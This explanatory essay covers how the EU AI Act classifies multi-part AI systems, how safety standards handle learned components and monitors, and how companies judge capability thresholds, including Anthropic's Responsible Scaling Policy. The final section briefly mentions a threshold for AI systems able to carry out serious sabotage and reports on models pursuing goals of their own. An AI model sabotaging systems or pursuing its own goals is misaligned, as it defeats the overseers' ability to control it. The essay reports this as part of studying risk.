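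The recruiter is a person, so has no tier, and does not lower the tier of any other part of the system. Human oversight is one of the duties that apply to a high-risk system, so the recruiter's presence may help the provider meet those duties, but it does not take the system out of the high-risk tier.

The pipeline as a whole is high-risk because its purpose is to filter and rank job applicants. The parser loses its exemption because the ranking model depends on the table it produces. The same parser would stay exempt if it only filled a database that recruiters searched themselves. If the company added a program to book the six interviews, it could probably keep that program exempt.

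The experience rule becomes part of a high-risk system too, at least when one provider supplies the whole pipeline. The provider then has to include it in the risk management, technical documentation and tests. Some faults appear only when the parts work together. Suppose 600 of the 1,000 applicants have enough experience, but the parser cannot find the work history in 5% of CVs because of their layout. It leaves the field blank for about 30 qualified applicants, and the rule rejects them because it treats a blank as zero. The provider would have to test both parts together to find these wrongful rejections, because a test of the rule alone would find nothing wrong and a test of the parser alone would show 95% accuracy.

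The ranking model makes the system subject to all the data quality duties, which cover training, validation and testing data. The experience rule has no training data to examine. For a high-risk AI system built entirely without training, such as an expert system, the amended Article 10(6) of the European Union's regulation applies those duties only to the testing data.

It is less clear what happens if the company keeps the rule apart from the AI, for example by asking about experience on its website and turning people away before they upload a CV. Paragraph 75 opens with "several AI systems", and a web form with a fixed cut-off isn't an AI system, so the company could argue that the high-risk system begins only with the parser. The European Commission does not address this. Its rule against splitting therefore works well against a provider that divides up the learned parts, but may do little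 when somebody moves a harsh hand-written rule outside the system, even though the rule still rejects the same applicants.

In the bank's loan software from the opening section, a trained model only read figures from payslips, and a fixed formula turned them into a credit score. If a provider sells the two as one credit-scoring product, the whole is probably high-risk, since paragraph 75 also covers "the components of an AI system" configured for a listed use. The provider could argue otherwise because the only learned component does clerical work. The Commission's guidelines on the definition left weather models outside the Act even though they contain a learned component that assists an established method. But in the loan software, as in the pipeline, an error by the learned component directly affects a decision about a person.

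### BSA's objection

BSA, a trade group for software companies, objects to what this means for suppliers. Its two-page paper, *Draft Guidelines on Classification of High-Risk Systems...* (2026), appeared in September, after the consultation had closed. The European Commission's page *Guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* gives the last day as 23 July, a month later than first announced.

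BSA argues that paragraphs 75 and 90 could make a company's low-risk system high-risk because of a customer's choice. If a company sells a parser for organising CVs, and a customer builds it into a ranking tool, the parser's maker might face the duties of a high-risk provider for a product it did not design and may not know about. BSA adds that two companies would then share responsibility for one system, which would make it harder for regulators and users to tell who is accountable. It also criticises the wording. "Genuinely separable" and "material influence" have no reliable limits, in its view, and could extend to an entire business process. (The paper makes a related complaint about general-purpose systems.)

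BSA wants the Commission to rely on Article 25 instead. Under that article, a company takes on the provider's duties if it puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or changes the intended purpose of another system so that it becomes high-risk. Under the amended text of the European Union's regulation, the original provider then no longer counts as the provider of that specific system, but it must still cooperate, for example by supplying documentation and describing known ways the system fails. A separate paragraph requires anyone who supplies a component for a high-risk system to agree in writing with the system's provider on the information and technical access the provider needs.

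This is a good answer for the parser's maker. The customer that builds and sells the ranking tool is the tool's provider, and the parser's maker is a supplier with a duty to help. Paragraph 75 is compatible with that, since it classifies the combination without specifying who must comply. Paragraph 90 is the problem, because its wording makes the component itself high-risk once it forms part of a complex system, which supports BSA's reading. Paragraph 90 also fits badly with paragraphs 77 and 78, where the European Commission bases classification on the purpose that the provider defines and assesses before release, since a supplier cannot assess a combination that does not exist yet.

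BSA's argument is weaker when the supplier expects the high-risk use. If the supplier advertises the parser as the front end for ranking tools, a customer who uses it that way has not changed its purpose. The paper concentrates on choices that the supplier does not control, and it does not discuss this case.

Article 25 also does not address the Commission's main concern. When a provider splits its own ranking tool into three modules, there is no other company to take on responsibility. Without something like paragraph 75, the provider could claim an exemption for each module. The Commission could address both concerns by limiting paragraph 90 to components that the same provider combines, or that their maker designs or markets for the combination.

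Article 25 can also leave the duties with the party least able to meet them. An employer that buys a parser from one company and a scoring model from another, then connects them, may become the provider of the resulting system. It needs to know how the parser fails, but under the amended Article 25(2), a supplier that clearly ruled out any change into a high-risk system does not have to cooperate or hand over its documentation. The requirement for a written agreement has no such exception, though it exempts most free and open-source components. The employer would be the single accountable provider that BSA asks for, but its personnel department might know little about how the software works.

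The European Commission is preparing separate guidelines on Article 25, which could settle who has which duties when companies combine their products. They would still leave open how to recognise a separable part. (Later changes to one part raise a further question, about when the whole needs a new assessment.)

### Safety components in products

The Article 6(3) filter does not apply to AI in products covered by Annex I. If such a product needs a third-party assessment, the tier of an AI part depends on whether it is a safety component. Since July 2026, under Article 3(14) of the European Union's amended text, a part has qualified as a safety component if either its provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks to people's health and safety or to property, or its failure or malfunction endangers them.

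The European Commission's draft guidelines quote the definition as it stood before the July amendment. That version already contained the two tests. The amendment mainly added an explanation of what a safety function is, which is consistent with the draft.

The European Commission's example for the test of consequences is an AI system that makes a household gas appliance burn fuel more efficiently. The AI is a safety component if the appliance's design means that its failure could lead to fire, an explosion or carbon monoxide, even though its purpose, saving energy, is not a safety function. A system that only plans heating times around a family's habits is not a safety component, because its failure would at worst leave the house cold or raise the bill. The Commission counts wrong outputs, delays and gradual loss of accuracy as failures, along with complete breakdowns, but the danger must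 be more than theoretical.

A provider has much less control over the test of consequences than over the test of purpose. Even if it always describes the gas controller as an energy-saving feature, the controller will still qualify as a safety component if its failure could poison someone. Annex III also covers safety components in critical infrastructure, such as gas and water supply, but its entry on recruitment has no test of consequences. A parser whose errors keep people from being hired can still be exempt on its own, because the filter depends mainly on the parser's task.

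The 2026 exception covers functions that only improve efficiency or convenience, unless their failure would endanger health and safety. This confirms both parts of the gas example. The exception applies from 2 August 2028, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation narrowing the scope of the safety component*. It does not mention property, although the definition does, so it is uncertain how the Act treats an energy-saving system whose failure could burst the pipes of an empty house but would hurt nobody.

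The classification in the gas example also depends on the rest of the appliance. Suppose the manufacturer adds a simple valve that shuts off the gas whenever a sensor detects carbon monoxide or a dangerous temperature, whatever the AI does. A failure of the AI might then only waste fuel. The European Commission does not discuss such backups, but a reliable one should count, because the test is whether a failure would create danger in that particular product. A conventional part could thus keep a learned component out of the high-risk tier, the opposite of the recruitment pipeline, where the learned ranking model brought a hand-written rule into it. If the manufacturer instead used a learned model to decide when to close the valve, that model would be a safety component because of its purpose.

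## Software safety levels and components that learn

A bank can take a scorecard outside the AI Act by having a person write it instead of training it. In safety engineering, writing software by hand doesn't exempt it from an integrity level, because engineers set the level according to what happens if the software fails, and a hand-written program can cause as bad a car crash as a trained model can. A system that mixes the two therefore nearly always gets a level, but its developers then can't produce the evidence that level requires for the learned component.

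### How engineers assign a level

IEC 61508 is the general standard for electronic safety systems in industry, and several sector standards descend from it. Engineers begin with a hazard, such as an exploding boiler, and define a safety function that prevents it, such as cutting off the fuel when the pressure gets too high. The amount by which this function must reduce the risk determines its safety integrity level, or SIL. Engineers Ireland's *Safety integrity levels* lists the target failure rates:

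| Level | Dangerous failures per hour | Failures when called upon |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 in 1 million to 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 10 million to 1 in 1 million | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 100 million to 1 in 10 million | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 |
| SIL 4 | 1 in 1 billion to 1 in 100 million | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 |

The hourly rates are for functions that work continuously or often, such as steering, and the last column is for those that rarely operate, such as the fuel cut-off.

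Testers can't confirm the stricter targets just by running the system. If a component runs for T hours without a dangerous failure, and failures arrive at a constant rate, a tester can be 95% confident that the rate is below about 3/T per hour. Showing a rate of 1 in 10 million per hour, the upper edge of SIL 3, would take 30 million hours, or about 3,400 years. Software also doesn't wear out like hardware, but fails whenever conditions trigger a bug. For software, IEC 61508 therefore pairs each SIL with development methods, such as reviews, coding rules and specific kinds of test, on the assumption that rigorous work leaves fewer bugs.

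DO-178C, the standard for airborne software, bases its levels on the worst effect a failure could have on the aircraft. It doesn't use software failure rates. Each level has objectives for developers to meet, some of which concern structural coverage, the share of the program's code that the tests exercise.

| Level | Worst effect of a failure | Objectives | Structural coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
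| A | Catastrophic, usually the loss of the aircraft | 71 | Every condition in a decision must be shown to affect the result |
| B | Hazardous, with serious or fatal injuries to a few people | 69 | Every outcome of every decision |
| C | Major, with possible injuries and much more work for the crew | 62 | Every statement |
| D | Minor | 26 | None |
| E | No effect on safety | 0 | None |

For cars, ISO 26262 uses automotive safety integrity levels (ASILs) from A to D, with D the strictest. Engineers rate each hazardous event for severity, exposure and controllability. Severity goes from S1, for light or moderate injuries, to S3, for injuries that people may not survive. Exposure goes from E1, for very rare driving situations, to E4, for situations that make up more than a tenth of driving time. Controllability goes from C1, where at least 99% of drivers could avoid the harm, to C3, where fewer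 than 90% could. The standard combines the ratings in a table, which gives the same result as adding the three numbers. A total of 10 means ASIL D, 9 means C, 8 means B and 7 means A. Anything lower requires only ordinary quality management (QM).

If the steering locks at motorway speed, the ratings are S3 for severity, E4 for exposure and C3 for controllability, so the steering software needs ASIL D. If another fault only makes the steering heavy, and engineers judge that 99% of drivers would cope, the level drops to B with the other ratings unchanged. In a car without a driver, nobody can take over, so engineers can hardly claim better than C3. Handing a task to a learned component can therefore raise the level while making the evidence harder to get.

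### When one computer runs software of several levels

All three standards require software whose parts need different safety levels to meet the highest of those levels throughout, unless the developers show that the less critical parts cannot interfere with the more critical ones.

Suppose one computer in a car runs emergency braking software at ASIL D and a program that logs fuel use at QM. The logger could overwrite the braking software's memory, keep the processor busy when the braking software needs it, or send a corrupted message. ISO 26262 classifies such interference by whether it affects memory, timing and execution, or the exchange of information. Developers can guard against it with hardware that blocks access to other programs' memory, fixed time slots on the processor, and checks on every message. If these protections work, the logger can stay at QM; otherwise, the team would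 have to develop it as rigorously as the braking software.

This test is easier to use than the European Commission's phrase "genuinely separable", because an engineer can list the ways one part could disturb another and block them. But isolation helps only when the critical part doesn't need the other part's output, and this limit matters for learned components. A camera model can run in its own protected memory, unable to disturb anything, and still cause a crash if the braking software relies on it to find pedestrians. The camera model therefore takes on the braking function's requirements, much as the CV parser lost its exemption once the ranking model depended on its table.

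### Why a learned component fits badly

At the higher levels, developers have to trace each requirement to the code that implements it, and trace the code back to a requirement. For the camera model, the requirement might be to detect pedestrians up to 50 metres away. The code loads an image, multiplies its pixel values by stored numbers called weights, adds up the results and repeats this over many layers. Much the same code could detect tumours in X-rays with different weights. The model's ability to detect pedestrians comes from millions of weights, and no single one of them corresponds to the requirement.

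Structural coverage fails for a related reason. In ordinary software, an untested branch may hide a bug, so developers use coverage to find code they haven't tested. A neural network runs nearly the same instructions on every input, so a test with one photograph can exercise almost all of the code. The resulting coverage score is almost no help in predicting whether the network will handle a second photograph correctly.

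Testing behaviour rarely gives enough confidence to make up for this. *Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026), which the safety consultancy Adelard wrote for the UK's nuclear regulator, explains why. A learned component's output can change abruptly between similar inputs, so passing two tests doesn't show that it will behave correctly on the inputs between them. Retraining the component to fix a fault may also alter its behaviour on every input, so the team has to repeat all the tests, whereas a programmer who corrects one line of code can usually show which other functions the change affects.

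Adelard also points out that developers tend to use machine learning for tasks that nobody can specify completely. If somebody could define the correct output for every input, a conventional program would probably be enough. With machine learning, the training data act as the specification, and they may not match what the designers meant. Better documentation won't solve this, because the lack of a complete specification is often why developers use a learned component.

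The older standards give little help with components that learn. ISO 26262 doesn't explicitly mention deep neural networks (*Towards a Systematic Risk Assessment of Deep Neural Network Limitations*, 2026). *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (2025) finds the same gap in conventional safety standards generally. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (Werner, Christensen and colleagues, 2026) traces the problem in aviation to the move from requirements-based to data-based development.

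*On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (Christensen, Stefani and colleagues, 2026) reports that researchers have shown machine learning can fit existing aviation processes up to level C for selected uses, such as recognising runway signs. Above level C, the usual verification methods are not enough. Part of the reason may be that level C requires only statement coverage, which a neural network meets almost automatically.

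### Monitors and split requirements

The usual remedy is to leave the learned component unproven and let a simpler part, called a monitor, override it. One example is the shut-off valve that might keep a gas appliance's AI from counting as a safety component under the AI Act. If a short conventional program controls the valve, engineers can trace and test every line of code.

Monitors become less dependable as the thing they check becomes harder to define. A temperature limit on the output is easy to write, but a monitor that checks whether the inputs resemble the training data is much harder to build, because no simple rule can decide whether a street scene is unusual. That monitor may need to be a learned component itself, with the same gaps in its evidence. Adelard advises against relying heavily on monitors for this purpose. It is equally wary of the confidence scores that many models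 produce. These scores depend on the model being checked and should not be used as probabilities in a reliability calculation.

Even a good output monitor can usually check only whether the learned component's output stays within safe limits, not whether it is right. Tight limits are easier to verify but remove some of the benefit of using AI. The monitor also needs a safe state to switch the system to. A chemical plant can usually shut down, but an aircraft can't stop in mid-air, and doing nothing may be the wrong response to a possible collision.

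ISO 26262 allows two parts to share one safety requirement through a method called ASIL decomposition. If QM counts as 0, A as 1, B as 2, C as 3 and D as 4, the levels of the two parts must add up to the original level. An ASIL D requirement can become B plus B, C plus A, or D plus QM. Each part must meet the requirement by itself, and the developers must show that the parts are independent enough that a fault in one won't spread to the other and a shared cause won't defeat both. IEC 61508 is stricter and allows two independent parts together to support only one level more than each supports alone.

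Decomposition helps less with learned components than it seems to. *Taming Silent Failures* (2025) proposes pairing an AI component responsible for an ASIL D function with a simpler monitor verified to a lower level, such as ASIL B, and a verified way of reaching a safe state. But splitting ASIL D into two ASIL B parts requires ASIL B evidence for the AI component too. If the developers can't produce that evidence, the component counts as QM, and the monitor and its route to a safe state must meet ASIL D. Most of the verification work then falls on the monitor, so the approach works only if the monitor can be simple.

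### What a shared weakness does to the failure rate

The case for a monitor looks very strong in numbers. Take an invented learned component that fails dangerously once in 1,000 hours, and an independent monitor that misses 5 in every 100,000 of those failures. The rate at which dangerous failures get past both is:

1/1,000 × 5/100,000 = 5/100,000,000 per hour

That is within the range for SIL 3. The learned component's own rate of dangerous failures is a hundred times too high even for SIL 1. A rate that high is practical to test, though, since about 3,000 hours without a dangerous failure would support it with 95% confidence, provided the tests matched real use.

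The multiplication assumes that the monitor is no worse at catching the failures that actually occur than at catching any others. Suppose instead that a share c of the learned component's failures comes from a cause that always defeats the monitor too. If the component's failure rate is λ and the monitor misses a fraction m of the remaining failures, the combined rate becomes:

λ × [c + (1 − c) × m]

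| Share of failures that defeat both | Combined failures per 100 million hours | Range |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | SIL 3 |
| 0.01% | 15 | SIL 2 |
| 0.1% | 105 | SIL 1 |
| 1% | 1,005 | Worse than SIL 1 |

With a shared weakness in 1% of failures, the system fails about once in 100,000 hours, about 200 times as often as simple multiplication gives. Making the monitor ten times better at catching other failures would reduce the rate only from 1,005 to about 1,000 failures per 100 million hours. To stay within SIL 3, the shared portion of failures has to be below about 1 in 20,000.

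Engineers have long allowed for common-cause failures in hardware. *SIL Calculations and use of IEC 61508-6* (2024), a set of slides from the 61508 Association, gives formulas for redundant channels, where beta is the share of failures with a common cause. The term for two separate failures contains the failure rate squared, which makes it tiny, while the common-cause term contains the rate only once. IEC 61508-6 suggests betas of roughly 0.5% to 10% for hardware, so 1% is not a pessimistic figure. The standard's formulas are for random hardware faults, though, and apply to a learned component and its monitor only by analogy.

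Two parts that run on separate computers can still fail for the same reason, and designers can easily build in such shared causes by accident. Fog can blind a camera that both parts use. The flight-control software involved in two Boeing 737 MAX crashes relied on one sensor at a time. Two teams can also work from the same mistaken requirement, or tune both parts on recordings that contain no snow.

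There is also no quick way to measure what portion of failures the learned component and its monitor share. Observing the complete system for long enough to show that it just meets SIL 3 would again take 30 million hours. Developers can provoke failures faster in simulation, but only failures they have thought of. In practice, they have to argue from the design that the two fail independently, for example because the monitor has its own radar while the learned component uses a camera.

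There is also some reason to doubt the starting rate of 1 in 1,000. Adelard considers it practical to treat a learned component's failures as random, although in principle they are systematic. A model that misreads wet roads may work for months and then fail repeatedly in one rainy week, so its average failure rate depends on the weather as much as on the model. Meeting a SIL also requires the corresponding development methods as well as a good result from the formula, so the monitor would still need evidence suitable for SIL 3.

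### What newer standards do with mixed systems

ISO/IEC TR 5469, *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), is an attempt to connect AI with the older safety standards. It covers AI inside a safety function, conventional safety functions that guard equipment under AI control, and AI as a tool for designing safety functions. It sorts AI technology into three classes. Class I can meet existing safety standards, Class II can't fully meet them but has known methods to make up the difference, and Class III has no sufficient methods yet. Separately, it grades how the AI is used, so a mixed system gets one rating for its technology and another for its role. The lowest usage grade is for AI that cannot affect safety because the developers have segregated it well enough.

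TR 5469 is a technical report, so it offers guidance rather than requirements. A three-part technical specification, TS 22440, is to succeed it. *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 1: Requirements* would give developers and assessors firmer criteria to check against. Part 2 is guidance, and Part 3 is worked examples. ISO/IEC plan to keep the scope of TR 5469, which includes conventional safeguards around an AI system. According to ISO/IEC, the comment period on the committee draft of Part 3 closed on 11 April 2026.

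For cars, ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), or PAS 8800, adds a kind of failure that rarely arises in ordinary software. This is the "output insufficiency", a wrong or inadequate output from an AI component that has no programming error or broken hardware. For example, a pedestrian detector that misses someone in an unusual costume may be doing exactly what its training made it do. PAS 8800 helps developers argue from evidence that no unreasonable risk remains. According to *Towards a Systematic Risk Assessment of Deep Neural Network Limitations*, the measures PAS 8800 recommends include redundancy, robustness tests and training on altered copies of the data, but existing standards together still don't fully cover the weaknesses of neural networks. ISO marked PAS 8800 "to be revised" in February 2026, just over a year after publishing it.

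The EU's aviation safety agency, EASA, has gone furthest in developing a substitute for the evidence that neural networks can't provide, which it calls learning assurance. Developers define the conditions in which the component will operate, show that the training data represent those conditions, and then show that the trained model performs well and stays stable across them. *EASA's Approach to Artificial Intelligence in Aviation* (EASA, 2026) also bases the amount of assurance work on how much people rely on the output. It applies the reasoning behind monitors to development tools, so an AI tool may need no qualification if somebody fully and independently verifies everything it produces.

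EASA also grades AI by its relationship to the people using it, from Level 0, which automates information without a link to decisions, to Level 3, which may operate with little or no human intervention in real time. Because these levels measure something different from DO-178C's, an AI that only advises pilots can be at EASA's Level 1 and still need level B software if bad advice could be hazardous.

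The aviation rules for components that learn are not yet settled. In November 2025, EASA proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI, partly to supply the aviation rules that the AI Act leaves to sectoral law. The proposal covers supervised and unsupervised learning but leaves hybrid systems for later, according to Avionics and Testing Innovations' *EASA’s first regulatory proposal on Artificial Intelligence for Aviation is now open*. In June 2026, EASA published a proposed third issue of its concept paper, which adds symbolic AI, reinforcement learning and Level 3 automation, and took comments until 12 August. A joint industry standard on machine learning in aircraft is also late. SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation to the US aviation authority, gave a target of June 2026, but Christensen and colleagues still called the standard forthcoming that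 August.

### Neural networks for aircraft collision avoidance

The most studied example of a learned component in a critical system is ACAS Xu, which tells an uncrewed aircraft whether to turn left or right to avoid another aircraft. Its designers calculated the best advice for a vast number of encounters and stored the results in tables. According to *Safety Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems* (2020), the tables take up more than 2 gigabytes, which is too much for older aircraft computers. Researchers therefore proposed replacing the tables with 45 small neural networks that approximate them and take up about 3 megabytes.

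Julian and Kochenderfer (2019), in *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, verified the safety of two simplified systems, one for turns and one for climbs and descents. In the system for turns, both aircraft flew at fixed speeds.

Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, then examined the original networks over the full range of speeds. They assumed perfect sensors, instant turns and an intruder that flies straight, all of which make the system's task easier. They started from near-collisions, with the aircraft less than 500 feet apart horizontally and at the same altitude, and worked backwards to see whether the networks' advice could lead there from a safe distance. They usually found such a case in under a minute. In one case, the aircraft was already moving out of the path of an intruder behind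 it, and the network turned it back into that path.

Ordinary testing would probably have missed the more extreme cases. When Bak and Tran ran batches of 1.5 million random simulations, each batch found about 17 near-collisions between aircraft flying at the same altitude. When the altitude difference was changing, they found only about 7 near-collisions across 100 batches. Full structural coverage wouldn't have revealed the problem either, since the fault lay in the weights. Bak and Tran proved safety for aircraft flying at 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second, but only for a version of the system that rounds its inputs to a grid. At slightly lower speeds, near-collisions reappeared.

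Christensen and colleagues, at the German Aerospace Center, use the original table to correct the network. They run the trained network on every point in the table and save a correction for each case where it gives the wrong advice. They call the combination of network and corrections a Safety Net. In flight, the system first checks for a saved correction for the current situation and uses the network only if there is none, so a bad network makes the list of corrections longer but doesn't make the advice wrong.

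The method was tested on the two simplified systems from 2019. The networks matched the table in 99.65% of cases for turns and 97.77% for climbs and descents, and the stored corrections covered the rest. With the corrections included, the systems needed about 5 and 223 mebibytes, compared with at least 4,096 for the ACAS X tables. An aircraft computer with 512 megabytes of memory could hold either one. On a workstation, both systems produced an answer in well under a thousandth of a second, and ACAS X needs one only about once a second.

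The guarantee of correctness means that the advice matches the table, so the Safety Net will reproduce any bad advice the table contains. The guarantee also applies only at the grid points, and the system rounds any situation between them to the nearest one. This approach avoids the shared-weakness problem because the developers know the right answer for every grid point and can check them all. Few other systems could do the same, since nobody has a table of the right answers for, say, every street scene a car might encounter.

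As of August 2026, the Safety Net is a demonstration, and the simplified systems differ greatly from the full ACAS Xu. The simplified system for turns fixes the speed of both aircraft at 200 feet per second, while the full standard covers speeds up to 600 knots, or about 1,000 feet per second. Each of its networks handles 53,792 situations. Christensen and colleagues estimate that a comparable part of the full ACAS Xu would have about 1.2 billion, and they warn against treating their memory figures as an estimate for a certified system.

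## Deciding whether a model has crossed a capability threshold

A company that wants to know whether its new model could help someone make a biological weapon can't test this directly, and it has no table of right answers like the one engineers used to check the corrected collision-avoidance network. It has to infer the model's ability from tests of related skills and then decide how sure it needs to be.

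### How a company tests a model

A capability threshold usually describes harm in the world, so testers first have to turn it into tasks. In Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the lowest weapons threshold covers AI systems that could significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and use chemical or biological weapons capable of catastrophic damage. Nobody can test that directly, so testers ask the model about laboratory problems, let specialists question it, or compare how volunteers with and without the model handle harmless laboratory work. Tests of hacking and AI research can be much more realistic, because testers can give the model a sealed copy of a computer network to attack or a programming problem that would take an expert hours.

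The testers then try to get the best performance they can from the model, which researchers call elicitation. They switch off its refusals, supply tools, let it reason at length and give it several attempts. Mistakes at this stage can make a model look weaker than it is. In October 2024, Anthropic disclosed that some of its tests had left out basic techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step or picking the best of several answers, though it thought the effect was probably small.

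The final step is to compare the results with the threshold. A single convincing demonstration can be strong evidence that a model is above it, since a model that breaks into a well-defended network unaided clearly has some ability to do so. Showing that a model is below the threshold is harder, because a failed attempt may reflect the testers' methods rather than the model's limits. For many models, the company can't show either, and the outcome depends on the policy's default. Anthropic's October 2024 policy applied the stricter safeguards unless there was a positive case that the model was far enough below the threshold.

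### What a pass and a fail are worth

Suppose a company thinks there is a 30% chance that its new model is above a threshold. Models above the threshold pass the company's test 95% of the time, but models below it also pass 60% of the time.

Out of 1,000 models in this position, 300 would be above the threshold, of which 285 would pass and 15 would fail. Of the 700 below it, 420 would pass and 280 would fail. So 285 of the 705 models that pass, or 40%, are above the threshold, compared with 15 of the 295 that fail, or 5%. A fail is therefore good evidence that a model is below the threshold, but a pass raises the probability that it is above only from 30% to 40%. At 40%, the company can't say the model is dangerous, let alone that it is safe.

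These figures are invented, and changing them shows how the value of a test depends on the models that take it and on how well the testers run it:

| Test | Pass rate above the threshold | Pass rate below it | Chance of being above after a pass | Chance after a fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The easy test | 95% | 60% | 40% | 5% |
| The same test, when weaker models have improved | 95% | 90% | 31% | 18% |
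| The easy test with poor elicitation | 70% | 60% | 33% | 24% |
| A much harder test | 60% | 5% | 84% | 15% |

The second row describes a saturated test, meaning one that nearly every new model passes. Passing it is almost no evidence that a model is above the threshold, because models below the threshold pass too. Passing the hard test in the last row is good evidence that a model is above the threshold, but a model that fails still has a 15% chance of being above it, since many capable models fail as well. No test in the table is good at showing both when a model is above the threshold and when it is below.

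Additional easy tests are less useful when their results overlap. A second pass would raise the 40% to 52% if the new test were independent and of the same quality, but two quizzes on textbook biology are hardly independent, because a model that has read the textbooks will pass both. The starting figure of 30% is also a judgement. If the company had started at 60%, because the previous model came close, a fail on the easy test would leave a 16% chance.

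Before Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5 in June 2026, METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, gave the model 38 of its hardest software tasks to get a quick upper limit on its abilities. The model did too well for the tasks to provide one. METR still judged that Mythos 5 probably couldn't fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks, but it relied on the trend across earlier models, some information from Anthropic and the mistakes it had seen the model make. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (ai.rud.is, 2026), a security blog's reading of the company's own assessment, Anthropic still rated the risk from automated research as low that summer, but was less confident than before because its best task-based tests had saturated.

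### How Anthropic came to give up fixed levels

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, tied levels of ability to numbered sets of safeguards called AI Safety Levels (ASLs). *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) describes the original as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that keep the risk acceptable.

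In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3, the level above the ordinary one. It added classifiers that screen requests and answers for weapons content, and tightened security around the model's weights. Anthropic applied these safeguards because it could no longer rule out that the model was above the weapons threshold, though it had not established that it was.

Better evidence was slow to arrive. Anthropic (2026) wrote in its announcement of the policy's third version that its models now passed most of the biology tests it could run quickly and easily. It could therefore no longer argue strongly that a given model posed little risk, but the passes weren't strong evidence of high risk either. Its position was close to that of the company at 40%. Anthropic also supported an extensive laboratory trial, but the results were ambiguous, and such studies take so long that stronger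 models are available before they finish.

The same difficulty then arose with a threshold for AI research, which covered models able to do all the work of an entry-level AI researcher. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed it, but said that confidently ruling it out was becoming harder and required assessments that were "more subjective than we would like". Crossing the threshold would have obliged Anthropic to write up the risks of the model pursuing goals of its own. The company had already promised sabotage risk reports for all later models clearly more capable than Opus 4.5, and it published one for Opus 4.6. This was a sensible approach because the reporting no longer depended on a difficult judgment about whether a model had crossed the threshold.

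Two weeks later, on 24 February, Anthropic replaced the whole policy, partly because it had found pre-set capability levels "far more ambiguous than we anticipated". Its other reasons were that governments had become less interested in regulating AI safety and that a single company might be unable to meet the requirements at the higher levels. As an example, it cited the research organisation RAND, which considers its strictest standard for protecting a model's files "currently not possible".

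### What the current version requires

Version 3.4 took effect on 8 July 2026, and Anthropic still listed it as the latest version on 2 December. It keeps capability thresholds but changes what follows from them. There are four:

- help with known kinds of chemical and biological weapons;
- help with new kinds of such weapons;
- AI systems with enough access and independence to carry out serious sabotage;
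- AI systems that automate research in key fields.

For each threshold, Anthropic's policy lists what the company plans to do whatever its competitors do, and separately what it thinks the whole industry should do. At the lowest weapons threshold, Anthropic plans to keep protections at least as strong as those of ASL-3. At higher thresholds, it recommends that all developers make "a strong argument" that their systems won't make catastrophe significantly more likely, but it doesn't give a fixed list of controls. Anthropic says it can't commit to following the industry-wide recommendations unilaterally.

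The firmest duties concern reporting. Anthropic must publish a Risk Report every three to six months, covering its public models and its riskiest internal ones. The report must describe the evidence on capabilities, the safeguards and the remaining risk, and explain why the benefits justify that risk. The chief executive and a designated officer must approve it. If they rely heavily on the argument that competitors' models are dangerous anyway, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must also approve it. If the report covers a model above the automated-research threshold and the public version omits information readers need to judge the risk, an outside reviewer must see an almost unredacted version.

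Anthropic still promises to delay development in two situations. It will delay as needed if it has a clear lead in building models above the automated-research threshold but can't yet make a strong safety case. It will also delay if all its competitors at that level have strong safety measures and its own fall short of theirs.

### A threshold met by forecast

The automated-research threshold is met if a model could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. It is also met if the pace at which AI capabilities improve doubles, automation plausibly accounts for much of the doubling, and the trend points to still faster progress. Doubling the pace means making two years of progress in one, and those gains compound. If computing power normally triples in a year and algorithms become three times as efficient, a normal year brings a ninefold gain, while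 a year at double the pace would bring an 81-fold gain (9 × 9).

Anthropic has rewritten this definition twice since February. In April it clarified that the doubling refers to AI progress, not to researchers' productivity, which could double without doubling progress. In July it addressed a case where progress would have slowed to half its old pace without AI, but AI restores the old pace. This is double the pace without AI, but Anthropic doesn't count it as crossing the threshold because such a case gives no reason to expect further acceleration. Anthropic acknowledges in the changelog that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

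Anthropic's August report put the acceleration below the threshold, a factor of 2. According to Zinner's newsletter article *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026), METR, which had seen the private version, calculated that the report's figures implied 1.97. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but thought those models might plausibly have crossed the threshold. Most of the researchers involved at both organisations leaned towards thinking they hadn't.

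METR also made a wider assessment of the position in October. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, summarises its estimate as roughly twice the rate of progress between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of about 1.3 to 3 times. That range extends from well below the cutoff to well above it. Cotra (2026), who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, read the public version and concluded in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold.

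On 10 November, Anthropic declared in a securities filing that the threshold had been met, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models. A day earlier, it had written that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though it was uncertain about this. As Zinner points out, both statements can be true, because the policy lets Anthropic count a doubling that it expects but hasn't yet observed.

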